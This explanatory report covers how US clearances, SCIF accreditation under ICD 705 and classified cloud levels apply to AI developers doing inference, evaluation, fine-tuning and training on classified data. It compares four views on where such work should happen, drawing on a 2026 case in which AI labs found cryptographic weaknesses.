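# Accrediting secure facilities and classified computing environments at private AI developers

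## How the United States controls where classified work is done

Classified information is information that US officials have formally decided to protect because its release could damage national security. Much of the work that uses it happens inside private companies, under federal rules on which firms, employees, rooms and computers may handle it. Those rules now matter to AI developers because government agencies want to run commercial AI models on classified data, test them for dangerous abilities and sometimes train them further. Some of that work could be done at the developers' own offices and data centers, and some probably belongs elsewhere.

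The system dates from 1993, when an executive order replaced agencies' separate programs with a single National Industrial Security Program. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Defense Department, runs most of it. *Industrial Security* (2026), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, reports that DCSA covers an estimated 90 to 95 percent of the government's classified contracts. The agency oversees more than 12,500 cleared company sites and 5,500 classified computer systems, with an industrial security staff of 479. AI developers join the program through the same process as other contractors.

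### Three levels, and the controls added to them

Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) defines three levels of classification by how much harm an official expects from a leak: damage to national security for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. Only the president, the vice president, agency heads and officials they designate may decide to classify information in the first place, and only if the government owns or controls it or it was produced by or for the government. A developer therefore cannot classify its own research, and a privately funded model does not become classified just because it is powerful. A separate law, the Atomic Energy Act, covers nuclear weapons data and has its own access rules.

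The order also requires anyone who summarizes or restates classified material to carry its markings over to the new document, so a model's summary of a Secret report needs the same protection as the report. It lets officials classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal something that they do not reveal individually. A training set or a bank of test questions could be such a collection.

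Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) is a control that officials add to a classification level, though people often describe it as a level "above Top Secret". The *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual* (2020), which sets the rules for contractors, defines SCI as classified intelligence about sources, methods or analytical processes that must stay inside formal access systems set up by the Director of National Intelligence. An SCI document keeps its ordinary level and takes a suffix for the compartment. An analyst with a Top Secret clearance may see what is in a compartment only after officials have briefed them into it.

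Special access programs (SAPs) similarly restrict access to information about a particular program, typically a weapon or a military operation. Security officers call classified material under neither SCI nor SAP controls "collateral". Developers need the most demanding kind of room for all SCI, but not for collateral Top Secret material.

### Four separate approvals

A company needs a clearance before its staff can see classified information. This is usually called a "facility clearance", which is misleading because the approval is a judgment about the company and does not cover any building. Under the eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a company cannot apply for one itself. A government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor it because of a real need for access. The company must be organized and located in the United States, and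 its senior manager, its security officer and the official in charge of its insider threat program must all hold clearances. DCSA also looks at foreign ownership, control or influence, which could complicate approval for a developer with large foreign investors.

To see classified information, an employee needs a favorable government eligibility decision at the right level, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know, meaning that the job requires that particular information. Companies must limit clearance requests to the minimum their contracts require and may not build up "a cache of cleared employees" for possible future work. People who are not US citizens can get at most a limited authorization, which goes no higher than Secret. This constrains AI laboratories, which recruit worldwide, more than it does most defense firms.

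The room and the computers each need their own approval, in addition to the company's clearance. Clearing a company does not give it the right to store classified material, and many cleared sites hold none. The government must also authorize a computer system before anyone processes classified data on it, however secure the room is. According to a briefing on secure facilities by the Society of American Military Engineers (SAME), the room is accredited before classified networks are installed, and different officials may approve the room and the computers.

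Suppose a government laboratory has tested how well a developer's model can plan attacks against a military network, and an official has classified the result as Top Secret with no sensitive compartmented information (SCI) control. An engineer at the developer wants to read the result in the company's office.

If the company has no clearance, or has one only at Secret, she cannot read the result as its employee, even if she still holds a Top Secret clearance from an earlier job. However, the contractor rules do not limit the agency's power to grant access directly to an individual. The agency could therefore invite her to read the result on government premises, though this would not give her colleagues access.

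An employee who lacks a clearance has to wait for a background investigation, even if her company has its own clearance. A cleared colleague who works on an unrelated contract cannot read a classified result for her, because he has no need to know.

If both clearances are in place but the office has no approved storage, the agency cannot leave the document there, and she would have to travel to it. The eCFR's *Storage* allows a contractor to keep Top Secret material in a government-approved safe, a vault or an approved open storage area, so the company would not necessarily need to build a SCIF (a sensitive compartmented information facility, the kind of room that SCI requires). It would still have to number its Top Secret documents, inventory them yearly and have two authorized people carry out any destruction.

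If she has everything except an approved computer, she can read a printout and lock it away afterwards, but she cannot open the file on her laptop. Doing so would cause a data spill, one of the kinds of violation that DCSA records. DCSA documented 815 violations of all kinds in fiscal year 2025. For an AI developer, the lack of an approved computer is the serious gap, because someone who needs to rerun the test can do little with a printout.

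If the result had carried an SCI control, a safe in an ordinary office would not be enough. The company would need access to a SCIF, and the authority that controls the compartment would have to brief the engineer into it.

### Rooms for Secret, SCI and special access programs

The simplest secure space is a room approved only for Secret material. One common form is the open storage area, where cleared staff can leave papers and equipment out instead of locking everything in safes. The minimum standards in the eCFR's *Open storage areas* require the builder to join walls, floor and ceiling permanently, so that a break-in would leave visible signs, and to fit solid doors with an approved combination lock. Most contractors apply for approval to DCSA, whose *Open Storage Approval Checklist* (2022) requires a justification drawn from the contract documents. A contract number alone is not enough.

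*Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (ICD 705), a 2010 directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, allows people to process, store, use or discuss SCI only in an accredited SCIF. Because the rule covers discussion, the walls have to block sound as well as intruders, which accounts for much of the expense. The head of an intelligence agency accredits the SCIF or delegates the decision to an accrediting official, who conducts a series of design reviews and inspections. DoD's *Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI) Administrative Security Manual* (2012) assigns that role to an official in the Defense Intelligence Agency for most Defense Department work, including SCIFs at contractors. The National Security Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the National Reconnaissance Office fall outside that manual and act under their own authorities,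 so who inspects a developer's SCIF depends largely on which agency sponsors it.

A special access program facility looks much like a SCIF and is built to the same technical specifications, but it needs approval from an accrediting official for special access programs. DoD's manual on these programs (DoD, 2025) requires that official to inspect the space before approving it and to arrange a new inspection at least every three years. A developer that wants to keep both SCI and special access material in one room needs both accreditations, plus an agreement that ensures each accreditor knows about the other's use of the room.

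### Classified clouds, air gaps and transfers between networks

Large AI models run in data centers, for which the Defense Department has a separate set of labels. The *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025), the Defense Information Systems Agency's (DISA) security guide for cloud companies, sorts cloud services into Impact Levels 2, 4, 5 and 6. The first three hold unclassified data of rising sensitivity, and Impact Level 6 (IL6) holds classified data up to Secret. All IL6 infrastructure must be used only for that purpose and kept separate from the provider's other systems, although DISA expects it to be a close copy of the commercial product. An IL6 cloud must also be in facilities approved for classified processing at the level of its data or higher, according to the requirements reproduced in STIG Viewer's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Operating System Security Requirements Guide* (2024).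 The government authorizes these cloud services in two steps, one for the provider's offering and one for each agency's use of it.

Impact Level 7 (IL7) is a looser term, because DISA's guide stops at Secret and leaves anything higher to other policies. An earlier edition had a section on clouds beyond Level 6, but the agency removed it to avoid confusion, according to DISA's *CC SRG v1r2 Revision History*. The Pentagon still used the label in May 2026 when it announced agreements with AI companies, and Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) described it as "a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems". A claim that a model is approved for IL7 therefore does not establish whether the model may handle collateral Top Secret, particular SCI compartments or special access programs.

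Engineers describe these systems as air-gapped, meaning that they have no connection to the internet or to less classified networks, but they are seldom completely isolated. For example, Microsoft's IL6 cloud connects directly to SIPRNet, the Defense Department's network for Secret data, and cleared US citizens operate it, according to Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*. A commercial AI model on an air-gapped system cannot search the public web or call the developer's servers, and the developer cannot monitor it for faults or deliver a fix overnight.

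Files cross the gap by cross-domain transfer, the controlled movement of data between networks of different classification. Staff may carry the files on approved disks or send them through a guard, a device that inspects each file and passes only permitted types. Some links use hardware that physically lets data flow only one way. Moving files up to the more secret network is easier, since the main worry is malicious code hidden in them. Moving files down risks releasing secrets, so someone usually has to review the contents. A finished model moves up as one very large set of files, but the error logs that would help its developer improve it have to move down.

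### Four kinds of AI work

"Classified AI" covers four very different engineering tasks. Inference means running a finished model to get answers. Evaluation means testing what a model can do. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on additional data. Frontier training means building a new model at or near the limit of current capability.

| Work | Chips | Data | Staff | Outside connections |
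|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | One server upward, depending on users | Classified questions and documents | Cleared operators and users | Each new version of the model comes in |
| Evaluation | As for inference, for the length of the test | Classified questions, answers or results | Cleared subject experts, plus people who know the model | Model comes in, findings go back to the developer |
| Fine-tuning | From a few to hundreds | A classified training set | Cleared machine-learning engineers | Model comes in, the altered version normally stays |
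| Frontier training | Tens of thousands or more, for months | Trillions of words, mostly unclassified | Hundreds of researchers and engineers | Steady traffic in data, code and spare parts |

Fine-tuning all of a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can take far more memory than storing them. A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills about a terabyte, which fits in the memory of a single server with eight current chips. Fine-tuning all of the weights by standard methods takes around 16 bytes for each, because the computer must also hold the corrections it is calculating. That comes to about 16 terabytes, or more than 80 chips with 192 gigabytes each. Lighter methods, which leave the original weights unchanged and train a small add-on, need far fewer chips.

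The activities differ even more in computing time. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for every token, or word fragment, that the model reads. If a chip performs a thousand trillion useful operations a second, fine-tuning this model on a billion tokens of intelligence reports would take those 80-odd chips about 20 hours. Training it from scratch on 20 trillion tokens would take some 14,000 chips 100 days. These figures assume that every weight is used in every step, which is not true of many current designs, but training from scratch takes 20,000 times as much computation as fine-tuning, and no design choice removes a gap that large.

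Evaluation needs little more hardware than inference, but it is hard to staff, and its results are hard to get back to the developer. A weapons specialist may not know how to get the best performance out of a model, and the engineer who does may have no clearance. A problem will not be fixed if the developer cannot read the finding that describes it. Fine-tuning raises a different problem because it changes the model's weights in response to classified text, and the model may later reproduce parts of that text.

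Frontier training is unusual because most of its data is not secret. A foreign intelligence service would want to steal the finished weights and the methods behind them, and under Obama's order these are not classified merely because they are valuable. A developer that trained a frontier model for its own business in a facility built to classified standards would generally be doing so to prevent theft, not because classification rules required it.

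## Four views on where classified AI work should take place

In 2026, while testing unreleased AI models, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The two companies announced this in a joint statement on December 5 (Anthropic, 2026). They say the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, but are not an immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the government's post-quantum standards, which are newer encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies reported the findings to the government, restricted access to them, and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

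The findings would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the labs have not broken encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. On December 2 the National Security Agency (NSA), which does the government's code-breaking, told operators of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the agency's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted material to decrypt later. A stolen method for breaking encryption could therefore expose old messages even after everyone has upgraded.

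The NSA also asked the companies to slow down. The request is well attested, but how far the companies complied is less certain. In a Reuters story published by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), two people familiar with the matter said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the agency's request. VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether all of them had, and the joint statement announced no pause.

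The same two people said the NSA has shown the companies proposed rules that would go further. The rules would require people in the AI industry to have US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, give the agency a first look at significant findings, and make it harder for commercial users to attack encryption with AI. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be binding or who would enforce them. Officials have rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science.

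### Where the findings could be kept

Neither company has said the findings are classified. However, one of the people who spoke to Reuters said officials could classify the work of some foreign cryptographers and then forbid them to read it.

It is unclear whether officials could do this, because Obama's executive order does not cover purely private research and the companies found these weaknesses while testing their own products. If the companies agreed to do further work for the NSA, officials could classify that work more easily than the original discovery. Officials could also classify the agency's own analysis of the findings, and that classification would cover any company memo that restated the analysis.

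If officials classified a method of breaking encryption, an approved safe would probably not be enough, because such a method is close to what SCI controls exist to protect. The company would then need an accredited SCIF and an approved computer, and its foreign staff would lose access. For a developer without these facilities, the quickest lawful option would probably be to move the material to the NSA and send cleared researchers there.

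Keeping the findings safe is harder because they are probably in several places already. Drafts, code and records of the models' output are presumably on ordinary company systems. Some people outside the labs also know something about the findings. Tsai quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who wrote that his company had received a briefing. Tsai also quotes a news report that British officials had confirmed an undisclosed discovery. A model that helped to find a weakness once might also find it again for someone else. The companies say they are adding safeguards to their internal models as well as their commercial ones.

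Officials would therefore have to decide whether to protect a document, a group of people, a model or the whole site where a company trains it. There are four main views on how much AI work should move into classified or similarly guarded places.

### Take finished models into the government's systems

The least disruptive option is to leave AI development where it is and copy finished models onto the government's own classified networks. This view is mostly implied by practice, including the Pentagon's May 2026 agreements with AI companies. Those agreements did not commit the parties to keeping all classified work out of developers' offices.

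The closest thing to a written plan is in RAND's *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, where Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) outline a way to authorize AI developers to supply federal agencies. A government office would first decide how sensitive the model's use would be. The developer would then hire an accredited outside assessor to test its security and submit a security plan. If the office approved, agencies could use the model for a fixed period, such as two years, with a new assessment after any major update. The researchers offer this as one of four possible approaches and do not say it is the best.

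The case for bringing models into government facilities is that the government already has the secret data and most of the cleared people. Moving weights onto a classified network is easier than moving secrets off one. A developer needs only a few cleared engineers and can keep hiring from abroad. An agency can also replace one company's model with another's without waiting for the new supplier to build a secure facility. This arrangement may be enough for inference and for tests that the government's own specialists can run.

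However, the developer still builds the model on an unclassified network, where an attacker could tamper with it before delivery. To address this risk, Mitch and colleagues would require the equivalent of Security Level 5 (SL5) for any model that handles Secret or Top Secret data. SL5 is RAND's highest level and is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. A developer would therefore have to strengthen security at its own site, even if the model ran in a government facility.

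The approach also helps little with discoveries that begin at the developer. In the cryptography case, the NSA could run the models itself. VandeHei calls it the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test top models for dangerous abilities, and reports that it already examines unreleased models and occasionally slows them down. But the researchers who know those models best would be cut off from the work unless they had clearances and were willing to travel.

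### Put small secure rooms at the developers

A developer could instead keep a few accredited rooms and isolated computers for cleared staff and sensitive findings, and continue training outside them. This view combines two proposals that different people made for different reasons.

Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish, researchers at Palisade Research and the University of Oxford, proposed auditing AI models in SCIFs. They were worried about leaks of unclassified weights. In January 2024 a large model leaked from the French developer Mistral, reportedly through an employee of another company that had a copy. Meta's LLaMA had earlier appeared on the message board 4chan a week after Meta announced it.

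A developer could let auditors use a model only remotely, by sending it questions and reading its answers. Volkov and colleagues accept that this prevents leaks, but they think it makes for poor audits. Without the weights, auditors cannot search reliably for inputs that make the model misbehave, may underestimate what it can do, and can hardly study its internal workings. In a secure room, auditors could hand in their phones at the door and have full access to the model, and they would find it hard to carry anything out. For less sensitive work, the three suggest locked-down laptops without USB ports or printing. A person could still read and type on one, but copying a large file would be very slow.

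The room Volkov and colleagues describe would not have to be a SCIF in the legal sense. A company is free to build a secure reading room for its own property. An accredited SCIF would admit only cleared people, which would exclude many of the academics they hoped to bring in. Auditing a frontier model also takes a lot of computing hardware, either in the room or linked to it. If the room held classified data, the government would have to approve that link.

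The other proposal is closer to classified work. Mitch and colleagues suggest that the government either grant clearances to vetted staff at AI labs to receive threat intelligence or give the labs declassified summaries that do not reveal sources. They note that some companies, such as Google, already handle classified data, while newer labs may lack the infrastructure to do so.

Together, these ideas would let people who understand the model work directly with those who hold the classified information. An engineer could read a classified test result and start on the problem the same day, as long as the fix did not reveal the result. In the cryptography case, a few cleared mathematicians could keep studying the weaknesses without making the rest of the company a classified site. Some officials may already expect such an arrangement. A reviewer of the audit proposal remarked that Defense Department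 policy staff tend to assume AI developers will use SCIFs at some point, though this was only an anecdote.

Clearances and secure rooms are of limited use if the government has little useful information to share. Mitch and colleagues heard in interviews that the information agencies give companies is sometimes irrelevant or impossible to act on, and that companies have to deal with too many agencies. A small room also protects a written finding much better than it prevents someone from reproducing the finding, because the model needed to do so stays outside the room.

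### Build frontier training sites to standards derived from SCIFs

If the model itself needs protecting, the place where a company trains and stores it matters most. *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), a commentary from AI Frontiers, describes the data centers that a "Manhattan Project" for AI would require. They would be fortress-like and modeled on SCIFs, with armed guards, no outside connections, no personal devices in the most sensitive areas, and staff who mostly know only their own part of the work. The project would also have to check that nobody had tampered with its computers before they arrived, so its security would go beyond that of most SCIFs.

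The argument for going this far is that the attackers could be the most capable intelligence services, which have upwards of 1,000 people for such operations and can keep one going for years. While hackers try to break in over the network, other teams can recruit employees, plant flaws in hardware and study a building's power use for clues about the model inside. Anyone who gained unrestricted access to the weights could easily copy them. The cryptography findings have made this concern more concrete. According to VandeHei, intelligence officials fear that China could steal the labs' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. He points out that the labs are responsible for their own security.

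The main difficulty is staffing. Background checks can take months or years, and by some measures nearly half of top-tier AI researchers are originally from China. Many engineers would also refuse the conditions. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would join a startup instead.

Sella Nevo, lead author of the RAND report that defined SL5, thinks this objection misreads the proposal. He told AI Frontiers that SL5 does not require a whole organization to work in a SCIF, because most work at a lab does not involve reading the full weights of a frontier model. The strictest conditions would apply to small groups. The most defensible form of the view keeps the weights in a heavily guarded core and most researchers outside it. This depends on whether those researchers can do their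 jobs through a narrow and closely monitored connection.

Commercial use creates another problem, which a more secure facility cannot solve. Nevo said there was no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that nobody could extract sensitive information from it, including the weights. Outsiders can also train a smaller model to imitate a larger one's answers. A secure facility therefore protects a model best while nobody outside is using it, which does not suit a company that makes its money by selling access.

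### Keep development unclassified, with strong commercial security

Other people think classified conditions would do more harm than good. The clearest statements of this view are about cryptography. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, by the MIT cryptographer Goldwasser (2026), supports careful disclosure of dangerous findings but opposes slowing the research that produces them. She argues that people trust an encryption method because many experts have attacked it openly and failed, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few labs. She also co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

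Castro (2026), writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that American consumers, businesses and the government could be more exposed to attack if researchers cannot look for weaknesses. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that the NSA's effort would fail because foreign AI companies would do the research that Americans could not.

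One of the people who spoke to Reuters said the pause had already set back Anthropic's cryptography work by nearly two months, at a time when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. The precedent for controls is also discouraging, because the US government tried to restrict the use and export of many encryption programs in the 1990s and ultimately failed.

Goldwasser, Castro and Soghoian were discussing research on encryption, but their reasoning also applies well to evaluating AI models, because outsiders can find faults that a developer missed and the developer can then try to fix them. It applies less well to protecting model weights, because a developer cannot take back a stolen model.

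Anthropic and OpenAI have so far kept their findings under company security. Their statement cites Goldwasser's warning that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that encryption was a special case and that the government was right to decide who sees such work and when.

A government can make security mandatory for AI developers without classifying their research. Mitch and colleagues describe such a legal regime, with inspections, government attempts to break in, and fines starting at $10 million for the worst violations. They warn that strict rules could slow innovation and burden small firms, but they expect self-regulation to leave security uneven across the industry.

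At the time, strong commercial security was also hard to define precisely. Mitch and colleagues compared 126 measures from RAND's Security Levels 2 to 4 with existing standards and found no formal standard for several of them, including ways to monitor how software interacts with a model's weights. Confidential computing, which isolates data and weights from the rest of a machine while they are in use, had never been deployed at the scale of frontier training. Without agreed standards, an outsider would struggle to check a company's claim that its security was good enough.

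Keeping work unclassified does not guarantee outside scrutiny. Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their methods, so most cryptographers cannot check these findings even if officials never classify them.

### Questions of fact that divide the four views

Much of the disagreement depends on questions that better evidence could settle:

- How long does an accredited room take to build, and what does it cost? Volkov and colleagues believed that SCIFs in AI hubs and universities could easily be cost-effective, but they left the analysis for later. They did not know whether working in one would reduce an auditor's productivity by 20 percent or by a factor of ten.
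- How much classified computing capacity is there? Taking finished models into government systems works only if those systems have enough current chips. A secure room without access to such chips is useful mainly for reading and discussion.
- How quickly can a new version of a model reach classified users? If Chinese models are about 90 days behind, an approval process that takes three months would use up the American lead before the government's analysts saw the new version.
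- What is the legal status of weights after a developer has trained them on secrets? If officials treat the new weights as classified, the developer cannot use them in its ordinary products. It is also unclear what should happen when a model trained only on public data works out something that officials want to keep secret.
- How many people need access, and could they get it? If Nevo is right that only small groups need to handle the weights, a developer could probably staff a guarded core. If most of its researchers need classified results to do their jobs, the limits on clearing foreign citizens would be much more damaging.
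- Who could review the work from outside? The government could clear a few independent experts to examine a classified finding or a model. That would be a much smaller group than the open research community whose repeated attacks, in Goldwasser's account, are what make cryptography trustworthy.

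## How a secure room is accredited under ICD 705

The time needed to build an accredited room depends partly on how many people have to approve it, and when. ICD 705 is only three pages long, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) left the practical detail to other documents. ODNI's *Physical and Technical Security Standards for Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), usually called ICS 705-1, sets the general requirements for a SCIF and assigns responsibility for each task. A companion standard, ICS 705-2, covers accreditation and sharing between agencies. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center, part of ODNI, publishes the document builders mostly work from, *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2020), which specifies details as small as the spacing of screws.

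### From a stated need to an approved design

Under ICS 705-1, planning for a secure room begins when an accrediting official agrees to sponsor the project, so a company cannot build the room first and seek approval afterwards. Sponsorship normally means that an agency has stated in writing that it needs the company to handle SCI under a contract. An AI developer might qualify if it has agreed to test its models on SCI, but probably not if it only wants to be ready for such work in the future.

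The project also needs a site security manager, who is responsible for security throughout construction and is the accrediting official's single point of contact. *Concept to Clearance* (Brown, Ramirez and Bonham, 2026), a briefing by designers at the engineering firm AECOM, says architects may deal with nobody else on security questions.

The manager and the accrediting official assess the risk together. They consider who might want the information, how someone could attack the building, how likely that is and how much harm it would do. They also have to find out who else occupies the building and neighboring buildings, but under the specification they must do so without breaking the rules against gathering intelligence on US persons. If a country with strong technical spying abilities has a consulate nearby, the room may need extra protection. The government's threat ratings are classified,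 and a document that links a rating to the room's address normally has to be classified too. An architect without a clearance may therefore never learn why the official required a particular countermeasure.

The results go into a pre-construction checklist, which the official uses to decide whether to approve the concept. The company should get this approval before it commissions detailed drawings, orders materials or signs contracts. The official needs to know how staff will use the room as well as where it will be, because the rules differ by use:

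- In a closed storage SCIF, staff lock all SCI in approved safes when they are not using it.
- In an open storage SCIF, they can leave it out.
- In a secure working area, they can read, discuss and process SCI but cannot store it. A temporary version of this allows less than 40 hours of use a month.

An AI developer that wanted to run classified tests overnight would probably need open storage, because a rack of running servers is hard to lock in a safe.

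While the concept is under review, the manager drafts a construction security plan. It covers the neighbors, the workers, control of the site, and how the company will buy, ship and store materials. It also sets rules for handling the drawings, which must be encrypted if sent over an unprotected network. The accrediting official must approve the plan before the company awards the construction contract, and must approve the final design before building starts.

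A separate specialist, the certified TEMPEST technical authority, reviews the plans to check whether the room could leak signals. Computers, screens and cables give off faint radio waves, which an eavesdropper with the right equipment may be able to turn back into text or images. The company fills in a TEMPEST checklist, and the specialist replies with written recommendations, which could include shielding in the walls, filters on the power supply, breaks in metal pipes, or more distance between classified and unclassified wiring. ICS 705-1 advises planning any shielding at this stage because adding it to a finished room costs much more.

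### Supervised building, inspection and approval

US companies must design and build the SCIF using US persons, which includes permanent residents and some refugees. The 2020 specification states a preference for citizens, and the accrediting official must ensure that the plan includes precautions if non-citizens work on the site. The site security manager controls entry, inspects the work periodically and reports any violation or departure from the plan within three business days. Site precautions may include identity checks, vehicle inspections and random searches.

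A company building a SCIF in the United States is likely to find the construction rules less strict than some accounts suggest. SAME's *Creating SCIFs That Secure and Inspire* describes surveillance technicians with Top Secret clearances who watch the builders, and secure storage for everything that will go into the room, "from bags of screws to entire air handlers". ICS 705-1 requires those technicians only on projects abroad where the builders are not cleared.

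Brown and colleagues advise architects to tell builders to "build to the drawings" rather than "build to ICD 705". This is sensible because the standards leave many choices to the accrediting official, so a builder who worked directly from them could produce a well-built wall that the official had not approved. Companies can also buy a prefabricated SCIF, but the specification warns that it may need modification even if the manufacturer claims otherwise.

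When the room is nearly finished, the site security manager completes the fixed facility checklist, which describes the room as built, including its walls, doors, locks, alarms and telephones, and notes any departures from the standard. The accrediting official reviews the checklist and inspects the space. According to Brown and colleagues, the room may receive an interim accreditation while the company tests it and installs computers and furniture, followed by a final review. The official then issues the accreditation, which sets out what staff may do in the room. The room's computers need a separate authorization.

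### What the walls, doors and alarms are for

The perimeter of a SCIF includes its walls, floor and ceiling. The standard wall has three layers of plasterboard, one outside and two inside, on metal or wooden studs with sound-absorbing material between them. It must run from the true floor to the true ceiling so that intruders and voices cannot pass above the ceiling tiles. Builders finish and paint the full height so that any hole would show.

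An open storage SCIF with no other security around it needs reinforced walls, because plasterboard alone would not delay a burglar for long. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center suggests either steel mesh, fixed to the studs every six inches, or plywood at least half an inch thick. A closed storage room where nobody discusses SCI has no special requirements for soundproofing or resistance to forced entry, because the safes provide most of the protection.

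Sound ratings are meant to stop people outside from eavesdropping. An ordinary SCIF wall should reach a sound transmission class of 45, so that someone on the other side might faintly hear loud speech but could not understand it. Rooms with loudspeakers or video conferencing need a rating of 50. Doors and ducts usually let through more sound than the walls, so builders may have to add seals or devices that produce masking noise.

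Each SCIF has one main door, with an approved combination lock, a deadbolt and an access control device. Other doors are allowed where fire and building codes require them. During working hours, an automated entry system must check at least two things, such as a badge and a PIN. When the room is empty, staff must secure it with the combination lock instead of relying on that system. The accrediting official can accept unusual building methods in many parts of a SCIF, but not an untested lock.

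The alarm must detect anyone who enters or tries to enter. Contractors must keep a current certificate from UL, the product-testing company, and renew it after any change to the alarm. The rules also limit how long guards may take to arrive after the alarm goes off.

A secure room needs ducts, pipes and cables, and each one makes a hole in the perimeter. An opening that is larger than 96 square inches and wide enough for a person to crawl through generally needs steel bars or a grille, with a hatch inside the SCIF so that staff can check for tampering. Builders seal the gaps around smaller pipes and cables. Metal pipes may also need a non-conducting section so that they do not carry signals out of the room.

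Phones, watches and other portable electronics are risky because they can record, transmit or connect to other systems. Nobody may bring a radio transmitter into a SCIF unless a specialist has judged the risk to be low and the accrediting official has approved it.

The 2020 specification requires radio shielding only when the TEMPEST specialist directs it. The specialist considers whether signals will be weak enough by the time they reach the edge of the space around the room that security staff can inspect. *Modernizing the Secure Area* (Fisher, 2026), a guide by a security manager at Honeywell Aerospace, describes a finished SCIF as essentially a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves. That description fits many SCIFs, but the specification does not require it of all of them.

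Security around a SCIF, which officials call "security in depth", can also relax the requirements it must meet. It could be a fenced compound, a building with controlled elevators and stairs, or an alarmed office area around the room. If the accrediting official accepts one of these layers, an open storage SCIF can use the standard wall, and guards may have up to 15 minutes to respond to an alarm instead of five. Security in depth is optional in the United States but required abroad.

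### An example on a shared office floor

Suppose an AI developer rents half of a floor in a San Francisco office tower. A software company rents the other half, and the two companies share the elevators and a corridor. A third of the developer's engineers are foreign nationals. The developer has agreed to test its models for a Defense Department agency, and some of the results will be SCI. The developer wants to convert a large meeting room into a SCIF.

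ICS 705-1 does not bar foreign nationals from working next to a SCIF. The SCIF would have to keep them out, just as it would the developer's uncleared American staff. The accrediting official would have to consider them in the risk assessment, along with the software company's staff, the tenants above and below, and any foreign consulates nearby. Engineers who are permanent residents count as US persons, so the warning about gathering intelligence covers them too.

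The official might well ask the developer to choose a different room. An internal room that backs onto the developer's own offices would be easier to protect than a corner room with windows and a wall shared with the software company. The chosen room's door should open into the developer's offices, where staff can leave their phones in lockers, rather than into the public corridor.

The developer asks for open storage because it wants to leave test servers running overnight. The official then decides whether the surrounding office counts as security in depth. The developer could install alarms and restrict entry to its half of the floor, but it would need a formal agreement with the landlord to count the tower's elevator and stair controls as well. The official might decide that an office where hundreds of uncleared people come and go at all hours offers little extra protection. In that case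 the developer would need mesh or plywood in the walls and a very fast guard response, which could be difficult to arrange in a busy downtown.

An air duct serving the software company runs above the meeting room's ceiling. The landlord would probably have to reroute it, or allow the developer to protect and regularly inspect it. The TEMPEST specialist may also recommend foil shielding, since the developer cannot search its neighbor's offices for listening equipment.

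The lease could be as hard to settle as the design. *Leasing SCIF Space* (Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore, 2025), by three lawyers at Holland & Knight, advises contractors to check whether they need the landlord's consent for alterations and how long getting it could take. It also suggests that a new lease settle who maintains the SCIF, approve in advance any upgrades the government requires, and let the tenant leave if it cannot complete them. The landlord may want the developer to restore the space when the lease ends.

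While the room is under construction, the developer has to keep curious employees off the site. Once it opens, most employees still cannot use it. The foreign engineers could not see SCI there, because their access is limited to Secret. The government's rules for officers from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand who work in American SCIFs would not cover a British engineer employed by the developer, because those officers come under agreements between governments.

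The developer would therefore have to divide its testing team. Cleared staff could read and work on the SCI results inside the room, but could not explain them to the foreign engineers outside. Better construction would not solve this problem, which might matter more to the developer than the building work.

### Waivers and sharing between agencies

If part of the tower made it impossible to meet a requirement exactly, the accrediting official could approve a mitigation, meaning a different method that gives at least equal protection. A mitigation does not count as an exception to the standard.

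If no mitigation were good enough, the official would have to ask for a waiver. ODNI's directive gives that decision to the head of the intelligence agency or one other named senior official, who may not be the accrediting official. The request must explain what alternatives the official considered, what risk would remain and when the room might meet the standard. Agencies also need a waiver to demand more than the standard requires, which should discourage each of them from setting its own SCIF requirements.

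Every intelligence agency must accept a SCIF that another agency has accredited without a waiver, an arrangement called reciprocal use. If the first agency waived a requirement that the room cannot meet, other agencies do not have to accept the room. Even without a waiver, they only have to accept it for the uses that the first agency approved. If the developer got approval only for closed storage, for example, a second agency would not have to accept the room for servers that run all night.

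A second agency that wants to work in the room files a co-use request, and the two agencies sign an agreement. The accrediting official can also approve compartmented areas, which are desks or rooms inside a SCIF for information that only some of its users may see. Such an area could let a developer work for two agencies in one SCIF. However, if the area stores the most tightly controlled material, everyone with free access must be briefed into every compartment kept there. A developer with only a few cleared engineers might find it simpler to brief all of them into both programs, if the agencies agreed.

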